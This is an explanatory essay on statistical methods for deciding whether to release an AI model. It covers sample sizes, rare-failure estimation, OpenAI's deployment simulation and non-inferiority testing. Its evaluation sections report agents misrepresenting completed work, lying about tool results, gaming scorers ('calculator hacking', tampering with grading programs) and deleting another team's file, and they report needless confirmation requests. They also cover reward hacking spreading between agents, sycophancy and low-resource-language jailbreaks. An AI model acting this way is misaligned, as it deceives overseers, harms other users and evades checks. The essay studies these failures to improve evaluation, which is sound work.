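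Loose limits need very little testing. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, imagines a company that will accept a customer-support model only if the 95 percent upper bound on serious failures is below 2.5 percent of billing disputes. A sample of 119 conversations without a serious failure would be enough to meet that limit, according to the formula.

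Strict limits require much larger samples. If the product with 100 million conversations a day shows no critical failures in 300,000 test conversations, the true rate could still be just under 1 in 100,000, which would mean nearly 1,000 critical failures a day. To show that there will be fewer than one a day, the developer would have to test 300 million conversations, or three days of traffic, and find none.

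The zero-failure rule can also reject good models. A candidate with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a tenth of a 1 in 1,000 limit, has about a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in 3,000 conversations. Allowing one failure makes rejection less likely, but the developer then needs about 4,700 conversations to keep the same consumer's risk.

Developers can test how a model handles rare, dangerous requests by writing those requests themselves. If requests for nerve agent recipes make up 1 in 100,000 conversations, a random sample of ordinary traffic will contain almost none, but a developer can write 3,000 of them. If the model refuses all 3,000, it probably fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 such requests, which corresponds to fewer than 1 in 100 million conversations overall. Both figures assume that the written requests resemble the ones real users will send.

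### Estimating failures too rare to count

The rule of three gives an upper bound on a rare rate, but estimating the rate precisely takes even more samples. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculate that estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about a tenth of its value takes around 10 million samples. Researchers have been looking for ways to use fewer samples, mostly through extrapolation or weighted sampling.

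Extrapolation relies on variation in a model's answers. A model may refuse a prompt 99 times and give harmful instructions the next time, so each prompt has its own probability of failure, even if a single test shows only a refusal. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate this probability for every prompt in a test set and keep the ten highest. They convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*). Among the riskiest prompts, this score tends to rise in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of prompts, so they extend the line to a much larger number. Using 900 prompts, they forecast the failure probability of the riskiest prompt among 90,000, and 86 percent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

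The method assumes that the line continues past the measured data and that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts users will send. In most of the experiments, the "failure" was one fixed sentence, whose probability is easy to compute, rather than any harmful answer. An error of up to tenfold is acceptable for an early warning but far too large for checking whether a candidate has worsened by 0.1 percentage points.

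Weighted sampling, or importance sampling, makes failures more common and then corrects for it. Suppose a developer alters a model so that it is 1,000 times more likely to write a certain harmful answer. Each time the altered model writes that answer, the developer counts it as one thousandth of a failure. In general, an answer *x* gets the weight *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*), where *P*(*x*) and *Q*(*x*) are its probabilities under the real and altered models. The sum of the weighted failures, divided by the total number of sampled answers, is an unbiased estimate of the real model's failure rate.

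In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) made their altered models by adding to the model's internal activations a vector that pushes it towards complying with harmful requests. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. On their tests of harmful answers, sycophancy and hallucination, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling. It requires access to the model's weights, which the developer has but an outside auditor usually does not. It also relies on an AI judge to recognise harm, and the estimates hold only for the prompts tested.

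Kim and colleagues apply the weights to prompts instead of answers, using mathematics problems generated from templates. Their program learns which versions of a problem a model tends to get wrong and tests those more often, which cut the number of model runs by a factor of up to 156. In one template, 82 percent of the errors made by OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7. Mathematics suits the method unusually well because the program can list every version of a problem and has the right answer, whereas nobody can list every way a frightened patient might ask for encouragement to stop taking a medicine.

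A third approach, for closed models, reaches a rare failure in stages. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) start with random prompts and keep those that produce the worst behaviour. They then generate variations of these prompts that produce behaviour at least as bad, and repeat. If a tenth of the prompts survive each stage, four stages reach behaviour with a probability of 1 in 10,000. They needed as few as 200 model responses to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, write extremely long answers. But their prompts are strings that a mathematical procedure assembles from another model's vocabulary, and they warn against treating the results as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

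That warning applies to some degree to all these methods. They make it easier to measure a rare failure on a known set of prompts, so they could help a developer compare a candidate with the incumbent on the same set, but they don't predict which prompts users will send.

### Why repeated answers count for less

The binomial formula requires independent conversations, so it is not valid for a sample enlarged by giving the model each prompt many times. Answers to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together.

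Let *m* be the number of answers per prompt, and let *ρ* be the correlation between two answers to the same prompt. If *ρ* is 0, one failure says nothing about whether the next answer will fail. If it is 1, all the answers to a prompt turn out the same way. The variance of the average over *m* answers is (*σ*²/*m*) × (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*), where *σ*² is the variance of a single answer. The first factor is what independent answers would give, and the second is the penalty for the correlation, called the design effect:

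design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Suppose a developer uses 200 prompts with 10 answers each, and *ρ* is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 2,000 answers are equivalent to about 2,000 / 5.5 = 364 independent ones. If none of them fails, the rule of three supports a claim that the failure rate is below roughly 0.8 percent, compared with 0.15 percent for 2,000 independent answers. Collecting more answers per prompt adds little, because even an unlimited number from these 200 prompts would be equivalent to only 400 independent ones.

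The correlation has to be estimated for each test, but it often appears to be substantial. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports that, for several models, a large majority of prompts produced no failures over three answers each, so the failures were concentrated in the remaining prompts. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in mathematics, where a few inputs caused most of the errors.

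A variation on a prompt adds more information than a repeat but less than a new prompt. The safety suite in *Thomson* (2026), a paper on continual learning in large models, contains 11,167 test cases, made up of 3,867 base prompts and 7,300 variants that use known attack techniques. If the variants were spread evenly across the base prompts and *ρ* were 0.5 within each family, the suite would be equivalent to about 5,700 independent cases. The correlation may be lower, because wording can greatly affect how a model responds. When Angell and colleagues rewrote harmful requests in ordinary language, without jailbreak tricks, the probability of a harmful answer changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, it rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. A developer with a fixed budget gains more from new wordings than from repeats, and still more from new situations.

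Repeats do help when the question is whether a particular prompt is safe. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), researchers gave a small Llama model each prompt 20 times under different settings and treated the majority verdict as correct. A single answer disagreed with the majority for about 7.5 percent of prompts. Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests. When a similar Llama model answered each request once, choosing the most likely word at every step, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of them. When its answers to each request were randomly sampled 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them.

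*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) argues from similar experiments, with 100 answers per prompt, that testing each prompt once underestimates the risk. That is true of the risk that a given prompt will ever fail, but one answer to each of many randomly chosen prompts is enough to estimate the average failure rate, provided the model runs with the same settings that users get. A sensible plan would use most of its test runs on prompts tested once and repeat only the prompts where a single failure could be disastrous.

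### Hand-written, adversarial and real prompts

According to Zhao, testers looking for faults should choose hard and suspicious cases, but testers deciding whether to accept a product need cases in the proportions in which users will meet them, because a fault that nobody triggers does no harm. Zhao cites a classic study of IBM software in which about a third of the known faults would each appear about once in 5,000 years of use. Fixing a hundred of those faults would prevent fewer failures than fixing one that appears every five years.

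Hand-written prompts are mostly for finding faults. Their main advantage is that developers can use them to test for dangers no user has yet run into. The failure rate depends on what the writers thought of and how hard they pushed the model, so a limit on that rate is meaningful only for that set of prompts. Models also recognise artificial tests much more often than they mistake real conversations for tests.

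Adversarial prompts overstate the failure rate by design. OpenAI keeps a set called Challenging Prompts, taken from real conversations in which its models had misbehaved. GPT-5.1 produced hateful content on 15.9 percent of the relevant prompts. In ordinary ChatGPT use, it did so in 38 of every 100,000 replies, about 400 times less often. The set is also less useful because its results do not reliably rise and fall with the rate in real use. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the failure rate on challenging prompts about sexual content rose from 5.4 to 6.6 percent, while the rate in real use fell by about a quarter.

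Prompts from real traffic avoid both problems, but most are harmless, so a developer needs an enormous number to see anything rare. They also cannot include uses that nobody has invented yet. Because they are private, outsiders cannot easily check the result.

### OpenAI's deployment simulation

OpenAI has tried basing its forecasts on real traffic. It announced the method in June 2026 in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*. The full study is *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026).

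The procedure begins with recent conversations between users and the incumbent, with identifying details removed. Staff pick user messages at random and delete everything after each one. The candidate then writes the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and AI graders count the known kinds. After the release, staff run the same graders on real traffic and compare the results with the forecast, a check that developers rarely make for safety tests.

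Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven involve disallowed or harmful content, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a search. The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, as failures per 100,000 replies.

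| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

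The first row is the best evidence for the method. Lying about tools, which means misreporting what a tool returned or inventing a result, more than tripled between the two versions. A release specification should catch this kind of value regression, and the simulation predicted it almost perfectly.

The last three rows give the strongest reason for caution, because the simulation predicted that fabricated facts, emotional reliance and calculator hacking would improve, and all three got worse. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something, and the observed rate was 21 times the predicted one. If the limit had been 20 per 100,000, GPT-5.4 would have been well under it before release and over it in use.

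The median error across all forecasts was a factor of 1.5. The study's headline result is how often each method correctly predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Where the rate of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92 percent), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54 percent). The two methods disagreed in five cases. Three of those concerned extremism, where no model failed on any challenging prompt, so that test predicted no change. The simulation was probably better, but 13 cases is a small sample. Across changes of any size, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

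A harder baseline to beat is the assumption that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. The simulation was more accurate than this baseline in 11 of 20 categories, and the main statistical test showed no overall advantage (*p* = 0.66). It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. So the simulation seems to help when behaviour changes a lot and to add noise when it doesn't, but a developer deciding on a release does not yet know which case applies.

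The researchers report that they registered forecasts in advance and revised them after GPT-5.4's release but before seeing the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they found two errors. One was a mistyped rate for fabricated facts in GPT-5.2, which had made the simulation look better than it should have. They say the corrected comparison with Challenging Prompts, which still slightly favours the simulation (*p* = 0.047), should not count as confirmation.

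To find the source of the errors, they had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own real conversations. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the failure rates seen in actual use. This one did not, probably because the test system generated replies differently from the live product, and the mismatch accounted for most of the largest errors. Without it, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The miss on calculator hacking, where the estimated rate was 1.7 and the true rate was 35.2, was therefore mainly an engineering problem. A larger sample would only have narrowed the confidence interval around the wrong rate.

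The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has a stated detection limit, which is rare in this field. With about 700,000 conversations, the researchers expected to notice any new type that occurred in more than about 1 in 35,000 of them (0.00286 percent). By the rule of three, a sample of that size would probably contain at least one example of any type more common than 1 in 230,000. Their threshold is higher because they expected to notice a type only if it appeared at least ten times, and because they allowed for up to ten new types at once. They found no new types in GPT-5.4's traffic. In a retrospective test, the audit would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, where it first appeared.

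OpenAI says its method can measure behaviours that occur in at least about 1 in 200,000 messages, and that rarer dangers still require adversarial testing. The main study excluded business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attachments and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. It also graded one reply at a time, so its rates are lower than the per-conversation rates a user would experience.

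Outsiders can run a less accurate version of this test. Williams and colleagues repeated it with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error grew from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but the test's ranking of two models was still correct 64 percent of the time, better than chance.

### The batch that does not exist yet

The arithmetic of acceptance sampling is the same for model conversations as for factory products such as tablets, including the binomial formula and the penalty for correlated items.

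The random draw used in acceptance sampling does not carry over to AI models. NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* describes an inspector who selects items at random from a lot. In a drug batch, every tablet exists when the inspector takes the sample, so each could be selected. A model's equivalent of the batch is all the conversations that people will have with it after release. The developer cannot sample from these because none of them has happened yet.

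*Types of Sampling Plans*, part of the documentation for the SAS statistics package, distinguishes between sampling a single finite lot and sampling an ongoing process, where the supply of items is effectively unlimited. A model is closer to the second case, for which the binomial formula is the right one. But the process that produces a model's conversations includes its users, whose behavior can change even when the model's weights are frozen.

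Zhao's remedy is an operational profile, a list of the situations users will bring and how often each will arise. The failure rate is then an average over situations, weighted by frequency, so it changes when the frequencies change. Zhao cites a study in which GPT-4o scored 90.9 percent on one set of reading questions and 55.2 percent on another. It would be right 87 percent of the time for a user who draws nine-tenths of their questions from the first set, and 59 percent of the time for a user with the opposite mix. GPT-4o has no single true accuracy, so a random sample of one user's questions is a poor guide to how accurate it will be for the other.

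A confidence bound from last month's traffic therefore covers only bad luck in drawing the sample, not the possibility that next month's users will behave differently. They may well do so because of the new model itself, or because the company adds it to another product, as xAI planned to do with Grok 4.6.

In 2026, OpenAI gave staff limited access to a model that could work on one task for a long time. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model failed in ways that the company's existing pre-release tests had not captured. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures and then restored limited use. Old ChatGPT conversations could not have provided a fair sample of that work, because nobody had yet been able to ask a model to do it.

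## Limits on variation between situations as well as on the average

A batch of tablets can contain the right amount of drug on average while some tablets contain far too much. Suppose nine tablets in ten hold 95 percent of the labelled dose and the tenth holds 145 percent. The average is 100 percent, so the batch would pass an assay limit of 90 to 110 percent. But a patient who takes one tablet a day would get 45 percent more than the prescribed dose about three times a month. Drug makers therefore also test the variation between tablets, and an AI developer could set a similar limit on how much a model's failure rate varies between situations.

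### The test for tablets

The test is chapter 905 of the United States Pharmacopeia (USP), a collection of quality standards for medicines. USP's *Uniformity of Dosage Units* (2023) tells the maker to select at least 30 tablets, measure the drug in 10 of them one by one, and express each result as a percentage of the labelled amount. The maker then calculates an acceptance value:

*AV* = |*M* − *x̄*| + *ks*

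Here *x̄* is the mean of the 10 results, *s* is their standard deviation (roughly, how far they typically lie from the mean), and *k* is 2.4. For most products, the reference value *M* equals the mean if the mean is between 98.5 and 101.5 percent, and otherwise equals the nearer limit. The first term therefore increases as the mean moves outside that range, and the second increases as the results vary more.

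The batch passes if its acceptance value is at most 15. With a mean of 100 percent, the standard deviation can be as high as 6.25 points. A mean of 96 percent adds 2.5 to the acceptance value, so the standard deviation can be at most 5.2. In the example batch, a sample of nine tablets at 95 percent and one at 145 has a standard deviation of 15.8 and an acceptance value of 37.9.

If the first 10 tablets miss the limit, the maker measures the other 20 and recalculates the acceptance value for all 30, with *k* lowered to 2.0. The new value must again be at most 15, and no single tablet may contain less than 0.75*M* or more than 1.25*M*. When *M* is 100 percent, the batch fails if even one tablet is at 145 percent.

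The limit on single tablets would be redundant in the first stage, because ten results with a standard deviation of 6.25 cannot include one more than about 18 points from the mean. The second stage allows a standard deviation of up to 7.5 across thirty results, so one result could be almost 40 points from the mean.

In effect, the test limits how many tablets can fall outside a range. *A Variable Sampling & Acceptance Polygon Approach for Content Uniformity* calculates that a batch has roughly a 95 percent chance of passing if 99.4 percent of its tablets contain between 83.5 and 116.5 percent of the labelled amount. A worse batch can still pass by luck, so ASTM's *Standard Practice for Demonstrating Capability to Comply with the Test* provides tables of limits that let a maker state, with a chosen level of confidence, that future samples from the same batch would also pass.

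### Tolerance intervals and the rule of 59

A confidence interval for an average is a range that probably contains the average, while a tolerance interval is a range that probably contains at least a stated share of the individual units. A tolerance interval therefore needs two percentages, one for the share of units and one for the confidence.

*Coverage Intervals* (Stoudt, Pintar and Possolo, 2021) calculates a confidence interval and a tolerance interval from 16 measurements of the iron content of a powdered ore. The 95 percent confidence interval for the average runs from 66.85 to 67.35 percent iron. The tolerance interval, which covers 90 percent of the units with 95 percent confidence, runs from 65.95 to 68.25 percent, more than four times as wide. More measurements would shrink the confidence interval towards a single point, but the tolerance interval only to the true spread of the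 units.

The ore calculation assumes that the measurements follow a bell curve. A model's failure rates probably don't, because a model may fail often in a few situations and almost never in the rest. Ten situations picked at random could easily all have a failure rate of zero, which would give a standard deviation of zero and a perfect acceptance value.

A simpler rule works for any distribution. If fewer than 95 percent of the units in a population would pass a test, the probability that 59 randomly chosen units all pass is less than 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8 percent. So if all 59 pass, the developer can say with 95 percent confidence that at least 95 percent of the population would. With 58 units the probability is 5.1 percent, so 59 is the smallest sample that works. Jose (2023) calls this the success run theorem, a common basis for choosing sample sizes in quality control. The arithmetic is the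 same as for the rule of three, but applied to situations instead of conversations. A developer who wants to allow one failure needs 93 units.

Nuclear engineers use a version of the rule for measurements. They simulate a reactor accident 59 times with randomly varied inputs and take the worst result as an upper limit for 95 percent of possible results. *Non-Parametric Order Statistics* traces the formula to the statistician Wilks. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, warn that this limit tends to be much too high. A developer could similarly use the highest failure rate among 59 types of situation, but the figure would be just as pessimistic, because the worst of 59 is on average worse than about 98 percent of the population.

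### Two models with the same average

For a model, the equivalent of a tablet is a type of situation, such as a user asking in Hausa about a medicine, and each type has its own failure rate. Two hypothetical models both fail in 1 percent of conversations. The even model fails 1 percent of the time in every type, while the uneven model fails half the time in 2 percent of types and never in the rest. The table assumes that all types are equally common and that each user stays within one type.

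| | Even model | Uneven model |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate | 1% | 1% |
| Worst failure rate in any type of situation | 1% | 50% |
| Chance of at most 2 failures in 500 random conversations | 12% | 12% |
| Users who see at least one failure in 100 conversations | 63% | 2% |
| Average number of failures those users see | 1.6 | 50 |

A plan that only counts failures in random conversations cannot distinguish the two models, however large the sample, because a randomly chosen conversation has a 1 percent chance of failing with either model.

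The models are equally good if only the total number of failures matters, but the uneven model's failures repeatedly affect the same people. A person who gets bad medical advice every second time is in more danger than each of fifty people who get it once. Malicious users can also look for the situations where the model is weak and keep exploiting them. The uneven model's average failure rate is also sensitive to changes in use, and triples if the weak situations grow from 2 to 6 percent of use. On the other hand, concentrated failures are often easier to fix once found.

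The rule of 59 would not reliably catch the uneven model. The rule allows weakness in up to 5 percent of situation types, and this model is weak in only 2 percent, so there is a 30 percent chance that 59 randomly chosen types would include none of the weak ones. The developer would have to test 149 types to have a 95 percent chance of including a weak one.

### Gray Swan's test of cheating

On December 1, 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched a public record of how models behave on 17 of its benchmarks. One of these, in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, such as by tampering with the program that scores their work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a case in which an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file another team was still using.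 The benchmark's score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These averages could hide large differences between scenarios. Astra would score 0.8 percent if it cheated at that rate in every scenario, or if it cheated in 20 percent of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4 percent, about the same as Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. Faisal reports an interval of 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Opus 5.5, but this describes uncertainty about the average, not the spread between scenarios. Gray Swan also publishes results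 for each of the scenarios' 11 environments, so anyone can check whether the cheating is concentrated in a few of them.

If a model passed all 25 scenarios, we could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that it would pass at least about 89 percent of situations (the *R* for which *R*²⁵ = 0.05). It might still cheat in one type of situation in nine. Scenarios in the same environment are also likely to be similar, so, like repeated answers to one prompt, they provide less evidence than independent ones would. If the 25 scenarios were equivalent to only 11 independent ones, the figure would fall to 76 percent. Both figures also assume that the scenarios were a random sample, but Gray Swan's researchers wrote them.

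A different set of scenarios can change the ranking. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes tentative results from another cheating benchmark. Fable 5.2 almost never cheated in nearly every environment but cheated often in two. It averaged about 10 percent and Opus 5.5 about 30 percent, although the two models tie on Gray Swan's test. The tracker is good evidence that Astra cheats far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, but a gap of a few points between two models may only reflect the choice of scenarios.

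### How uneven models are in practice

Some of the clearest evidence that safety varies between situations comes from comparing languages. In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful English requests into languages with little training data. The share that got past a widely used model's safeguards rose from under 1 percent to 79 percent, as *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts. A review of later studies, *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), finds that models are consistently less safe in such languages. According to *LSR* (2026), a benchmark for West African languages, a model that is 90 percent safe in English may comply with 45 to 65 percent of harmful requests in those languages. Few people can choose their first language, so differences in safety between languages are also differences between groups of users.

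But a model's least safe language can be a common one. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), GPT models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese, but across all the models tested, English was the least safe language, 6 to 9 percentage points worse than the low-resource languages. Models sometimes seemed safe in the rarer languages only because they misunderstood the request, but this happened in 2.2 percent of cases, and correcting for it changed the results by less than a point. Models also differ greatly within the same group of languages. *IndicSafe* (2026) tested ten models in 12 South Asian languages and found that 18.7 percent of all answers were unsafe, but the rate for the Qwen model was 49.5 percent. A developer therefore cannot test a model in one "hard" language and assume that, if it is safe there, it is safe in every language.

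Sycophancy also varies by topic. In 2026 Anthropic sampled a million conversations with its model Claude and looked for sycophancy in those where people wanted personal guidance. Its classifier found sycophancy in 9 percent of these conversations overall, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2026). This model would have passed a limit of 10 percent on the average, even though its rate on spirituality was almost four times that. Finding a weak spot can also help a developer fix it. Anthropic made training data about guidance, and Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6, with improvements on other topics as well.

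An agent's behaviour can also depend on what the agents around it do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six leading models. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Testing agents alone would therefore reveal little about their behaviour in a team, and a specification for a product that uses teams should set a separate limit for that situation.

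There is less evidence about conversation length. According to Faisal, Gray Swan found that safeguards against helping with chemical and biological weapons weaken under sustained pressure. That finding concerns people trying to break the safeguards, and ordinary long conversations may be different.

A new version can improve on average while getting worse in one respect. Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad (2026), in *Alteron*, compared successive versions of small text classifiers. After one round of retraining, accuracy on a set of questions rose from 46 to 73 percent. But when the researchers inserted extra spaces into examples that both versions had classified correctly, the share still classified correctly fell from 69 to 45 percent. Their tool sets a limit for each kind of change to the text, so it blocked the new version despite the better average. These classifiers are much simpler than a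 chatbot, and extra spaces are not an ethical matter, but separate limits for predefined subsets of situations could work the same way for honesty or sycophancy.

### Listing the situations

The rule of 59 requires a random draw from a population, but situations can't be listed and counted the way tablets can. "Medical advice" could be one type of situation or a thousand. If the developer merges the uneven model's weak situations, which make up 2 percent of use, with another 18 percent where it never fails, the combined type has a failure rate of only 5 percent, and the same model might now pass. A developer could meet almost any limit by making the categories broad enough.

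One remedy is to build the list from real conversations, sorted by topic as Anthropic did, and to finalize it before testing the candidate. The confidence statement then covers only the situations on that list. The developer must also decide whether all types count equally. Weighting them by traffic protects the most users, but it lets a model pass even if it fails badly in a language few customers speak. Equal weights protect small groups better. Languages are an easier case because a developer can list the ones its customers use and test them all instead of a sample.

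### Estimating the rate in each situation

A laboratory can measure the drug in a single tablet fairly precisely, but a situation's failure rate has to be estimated from repeated runs. Gray Swan runs each variant of a scenario five times. An agent that cheats in 10 percent of runs has a 59 percent chance of not cheating in any of the five, so that result does not show that the scenario is safe.

Suppose a developer wants to show that at least 95 percent of situation types have failure rates below 5 percent. One simple test is to hold 59 conversations in each of 59 types and allow no failures. This takes only 3,481 conversations, but the even model, which fails 1 percent of the time in every type, would almost certainly fail at least once and be rejected.

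A better plan is to hold 400 conversations of each type and allow up to 12 failures per type. A type with a 5 percent failure rate then has about a 4 percent chance of passing. Because weak types sometimes pass, the developer needs 61 types instead of 59, for a total of 24,400 conversations. The even model would have less than a 2 percent chance of failing one or more types. The uneven model would still pass 29 percent of the time, since 95 percent coverage allows a few weak types. The developer could add an outer limit, like the one for single tablets, that blocks release if any type fails in more than, for example, 20 percent of its conversations. This would help only if the weak type was among those tested.

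## Deciding whether a candidate is worse than the incumbent

A non-inferiority margin limits how far the candidate's true failure rate may exceed the incumbent's, but a developer has only estimates of these rates. If the candidate's measured failure rate is 2 percentage points higher and the margin is 3 points, the true difference could easily be 0 or 5 points. The developer needs a rule for such cases, and a badly chosen rule can make even a strict margin useless.

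### Three rules for the same result

Let *ŵ* be the estimated worsening, the candidate's measured failure rate minus the incumbent's. Let *SE* be its standard error, the typical size of the chance error in that estimate. *SE* shrinks as the test gets larger. The margin is *d*, as before, and *z* is 1.645, the value for one-sided 95 percent confidence.

| Rule | Release the candidate if |
|---|---|
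| Point estimate | *ŵ* ≤ *d* |
| No detected harm | *ŵ* − *z* × *SE* ≤ *d* |
| Non-inferiority | *ŵ* + *z* × *SE* ≤ *d* |

The point-estimate rule makes no allowance for chance. Under the no-detected-harm rule, the developer blocks a release only if the measured worsening still exceeds the margin after subtracting an allowance for chance. Under the non-inferiority rule, the developer releases the candidate only if the measured worsening stays within the margin after adding an equal allowance. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) explains that a non-inferiority test starts from the hypothesis that the candidate is unacceptably worse, and that this hypothesis is rejected only if there is enough evidence against it.

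According to FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (2016), drug researchers use non-inferiority trials to show that a medicine works, usually because they cannot run a trial designed to show that it is better than a placebo or another treatment. Guidance from EMA, the European Union's drug regulator, recommends fixing the margin in the trial's protocol and requiring the whole 95 percent confidence interval to lie on the right side of it. Because the interval is two-sided, a drug that is worse by exactly the margin has a 2.5 percent chance of passing, compared with 5 percent when *z* is 1.645.

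The no-detected-harm rule is not a non-inferiority test, though people often treat it as one. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) warns against reading a confidence interval that contains zero as evidence that two methods are alike. The interval may be wide enough to contain zero only because the test was small.

Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, give an example in which the candidate is truly 20 points worse than the incumbent, the margin is 5 points and the standard error is 10. Under the no-detected-harm rule, the candidate passes unless it measures more than 5 + 16.45 = 21.45 points worse, so it passes with probability 0.558. Under the non-inferiority rule, it passes only if it measures at least 11.45 points *better* than the incumbent, which has a probability of 0.0008.

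The table applies the same formulas to other standard errors.

| Standard error | Passes point estimate | Passes no detected harm | Passes non-inferiority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.1% | 9% | under 0.001% |
| 10 points | 7% | 56% | 0.08% |
| 20 points | 23% | 81% | 0.8% |

Under the no-detected-harm rule, a developer could get this candidate released by testing it less. The non-inferiority rule keeps its chance of passing below 5 percent however noisy the test is. Under that rule, a poor test makes good candidates more likely to be rejected, so a developer that wants to release its models has a reason to test them well.

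### GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Thinking

An OpenAI test shows how differently the rules can treat an ordinary result. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short conversations that test 225 clauses of the company's Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking grades each reply five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and the reply counts as compliant if the median grade is 6 or 7.

| Model | Compliance |
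|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

Suppose that GPT-5 Thinking were the incumbent and GPT-5.4 Thinking the candidate, although OpenAI released other versions between them. Their failure rates are 11 and 13 percent, so the estimated worsening is 2 points. If each model had answered its own random sample of 596 prompts once, the standard error would be

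√(0.11 × 0.89 / 596 + 0.13 × 0.87 / 596) ≈ 0.019, or 1.9 points

Multiplying by 1.645 gives an allowance of 3.1 points. Compliance might therefore have risen by as much as 1.1 points or fallen by as much as 5.1. With a margin of 3 points, chosen only for illustration, GPT-5.4 Thinking passes the point-estimate rule and the no-detected-harm rule but fails the non-inferiority rule.

That failure is not evidence that GPT-5.4 Thinking is worse. A test of this size would fail many good models. If both models truly complied 88 percent of the time, the candidate would have only a 48 percent chance of passing. Statisticians call this probability the test's power, and they often aim for 80 percent. The number of prompts needed for each model is then

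*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.88 × 0.12 / 0.03² ≈ 1,450

where 0.842 is the value that corresponds to 80 percent power. At the 2.5 percent level that drug regulators use, it would take about 1,840.

The denominator is the square of the difference between the true worsening and the margin. If GPT-5.4 Thinking really is 2 points worse, it is within the margin by only 1 point, and the test would need about 13,000 prompts per model for 80 percent power. A developer that expects its candidates to use up most of the margin needs a much larger test.

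The standard error of 1.9 points is approximate. According to the documentation for OpenAI's *Model Spec Evals*, the published rates average 20 answers to each prompt, which makes them more precise than single answers would be. But prompts about the same clause may be related, and Miller (2024) found in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test.

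Guo and Wolfe also caution that the scores do not weight prompts by importance or by how often similar situations arise. A 2-point fall could come from badly formatted haiku or from lies, so a release specification would need to compare the models on each behaviour separately.

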